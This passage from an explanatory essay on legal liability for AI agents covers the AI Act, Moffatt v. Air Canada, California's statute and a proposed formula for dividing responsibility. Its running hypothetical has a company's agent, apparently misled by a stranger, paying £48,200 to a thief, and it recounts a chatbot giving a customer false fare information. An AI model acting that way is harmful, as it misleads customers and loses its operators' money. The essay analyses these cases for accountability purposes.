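For a system already in use on the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private company could therefore keep running an old high-risk agent without these duties for years. The amendment also lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this doesn't make agents high-risk.

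The Act's penalties don't determine who compensates a victim. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their claims, but abandoned it in 2025.

### How existing law treats automated acts

Long before language models, US law had to decide whether a computer could bind its owner to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. Under the federal E-Sign Act (2000), a party cannot escape a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to that party.

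If Ledger had ordered 500 chairs, these laws would make it hard for the company to cancel on the grounds that no employee had read the order. They offer less guidance on a theft. Under the condition in the E-Sign Act, someone also still has to show that the action was the company's. If a thief had copied the company's key and placed the order from elsewhere, the gateway's records could help the company deny placing it.

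*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied the same basic idea to a chatbot's statements. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of what its chatbot told customers, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

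The decision is persuasive, but other courts don't have to follow it because it came from a small-claims tribunal. It also concerned wrong information rather than an agent that moved money. The airline controlled both the chatbot and the policy, whereas in Dana's case a stranger supplied the wrong information and another company supplied the model.

California has since blocked a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

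Baker Botts also describes accountability as shifting to those who built, modified or deployed the AI. The statute removes one excuse but does not make all of them liable. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that people in the state already had to answer for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A supplier suing Dana's company for negligence would still have to show that the company had been careless, and the company could still dispute the cause of the loss or argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

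The statute therefore makes good records more useful. If a company can't blame the agent's autonomy, the dispute will be about cause and foreseeability, and the replays, the approval record and the gateway's rules are all relevant to both. But the statute and *Moffatt* deal mainly with claims by outsiders, and neither sets out how to divide the loss between the company, Omar and the model developer.

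### When everyone had a part

Some people argue that responsibility for an agent's action is spread so widely that nobody can fairly bear it. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which each add-on to an agent passes its own safety review, but combining them breaks regulations. The add-ons' developers, the platform and the company running the agent each contributed, in proportions that nobody planned. No single party did anything bad enough to deserve the blame, so the victim has nobody to hold responsible.

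Much the same could happen in Dana's case, where the screen's designers, the finance managers and the engineers each made an understandable assumption. Blaming any one of them for the whole £48,200 would be unfair.

The usual reply is that an organisation can assign duties in advance, as the Five Eyes guidance recommends. If the company had made the head of finance responsible for having every new account verified, the three groups' assumptions would matter much less. An investigator could ask whether she arranged the check and whether the company gave her the means to do so. Hu and colleagues propose a "responsibility envelope" for this purpose, a document in which each party sets out its obligations and when it may intervene.

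For high-risk systems, the AI Act's amended Article 25 similarly requires a provider and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The amendment also makes breaches punishable by a fine. The duty doesn't cover free open-source tools, other than general-purpose AI models.

A large model developer could use its bargaining power to push every duty onto a small customer that can't inspect the model. Hu and colleagues also point out that whoever tests how add-ons work together bears the cost, while everyone on the platform benefits. Each party has a reason to leave the testing to someone else, so a voluntary scheme may leave it unassigned, even though it is the most useful duty.

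The reply still seems right for most cases like Dana's. Misdirected invoice payments are a familiar fraud, and a company can require a check on new accounts without predicting exactly how an agent will fail. A duty is fair if the person who has it also has the information, authority and time to carry it out. The original argument is stronger when a harm comes from a combination of events nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Insurance or a compensation fund would then help the victim more than a search for someone to blame.

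### Can a number settle the question of fault?

Hu and colleagues go further and propose calculating each party's share of responsibility. They start from each party's causal contribution, κ, which replays can approximate, and count only parties that should have foreseen the harm:

share(p) ∝ κ(p) × f(p)

Here, f(p) is 1 if a reasonably informed party in the same role should have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. This standard stops a company from escaping responsibility by avoiding safety tests and then pleading ignorance. The shares must satisfy

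sum of all parties' shares + institutional share = 1,

where the institutional share belongs to bodies such as regulators and standards organisations that could have closed a gap but didn't.

Suppose replays of Dana's case put the chance of the loss at 0.7. Removing Dana's request, Omar's approval or the company's decision not to check accounts brings it to zero, so each has a contribution of 0.7. Suppose a more resistant model would have reduced the chance to 0.3, which gives the developer a contribution of 0.4. If the institutional share is zero, the results depend heavily on whether Omar should have foreseen the theft:

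| Party | Causal contribution | Share if Omar couldn't have foreseen it | Share if he should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.7 | 64% | 39% |
| The model developer | 0.4 | 36% | 22% |
| Omar | 0.7 | 0% | 39% |
| Dana | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

One yes-or-no judgement determines whether Omar bears no responsibility or as much as the company. The parties would be arguing about that judgement, which the formula takes as an input.

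The institutional share is also undetermined. Hu and colleagues define it as whatever the other parties don't bear, but proportionality fixes only the ratios between those parties. If institutions were assigned half, the company's share in the first column would drop from 64% to 32% and still satisfy the formula.

The calculation leaves out the attacker. Hu and colleagues divide responsibility among parties in the deployment chain, and link each party to the components it developed, deployed or maintained. If an assessor added the attacker with a contribution of 0.7, the company's share in the first column would fall to 39%, and the attacker's share would be the same. Most people would surely want the attacker to bear much more responsibility than the company he robbed.

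In the full version, each party has a score for every dimension of responsibility, such as regulation, standards or professional practice, and weights determine how much each dimension counts. Hu and colleagues accept that communities will disagree about the weights, but argue that writing them down makes the disagreements visible and open to challenge. This is the best argument for the measure. Two assessors who reached different totals could see whether they disagreed about cause, foreseeability or values, although they couldn't use the calculation to settle who was right.

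Hu and colleagues' experiments don't fill this gap. They trained monitors to predict, from the early part of a run, whether an agent would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In a web-browsing example, a redirect to an outside search engine had a risk score of 0.434. They take this as a sign that the platform operator failed to restrict where the agent could go. The score is evidence that runs like this often fail, but it can't show that the operator had a duty to block the redirect.

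### The person who clicked "approve"

Detailed records could make it easier to blame the wrong person. Omar's approval is recorded with his name and the exact time, while the decision to leave the account number off his screen may appear only in an old design document. The company controls the screen and the log, so it could record every click but little about the conditions in which people clicked. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

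Poor records wouldn't protect Omar, though, because the copy of his screen is his best defence. The remedy is to keep more evidence about the approval and to treat a bare click as weak evidence. Before the approval can count against Omar, the record should show:

- what his screen displayed, including the detail he supposedly missed;
- that the payment Payer sent matched the one he approved;
- that Omar himself gave the approval, and not someone using his open session;
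- what the company had asked him to check, and whether it had given him the training and information to do so;
- how many requests he had to handle that day, and how long he had for this one;
- whether he could refuse or ask for help without being penalised for the delay.

IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, also warns in relation to the AI Act that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversaw a system. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, and where they can take a problem. A company with only the name could blame the reviewer but would have little proof of oversight.

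Refusals matter too. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing cases where people override an AI system. If Omar had rejected three payments in May because he couldn't see the account numbers, those rejections would be strong evidence that the company knew about the fault in its screen. Approvers should therefore be able to give a reason when they refuse and keep a copy of what they saw.

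In Dana's case, the approval shows only that Omar agreed to pay the supplier £48,200. He would fairly bear some of the responsibility if his screen had displayed the new account with a warning that it wasn't in the supplier file, he had been trained to phone the supplier, and he had approved the payment within two seconds on a quiet afternoon. The company would still have to explain why one click was enough to send the money to an account it had never verified.
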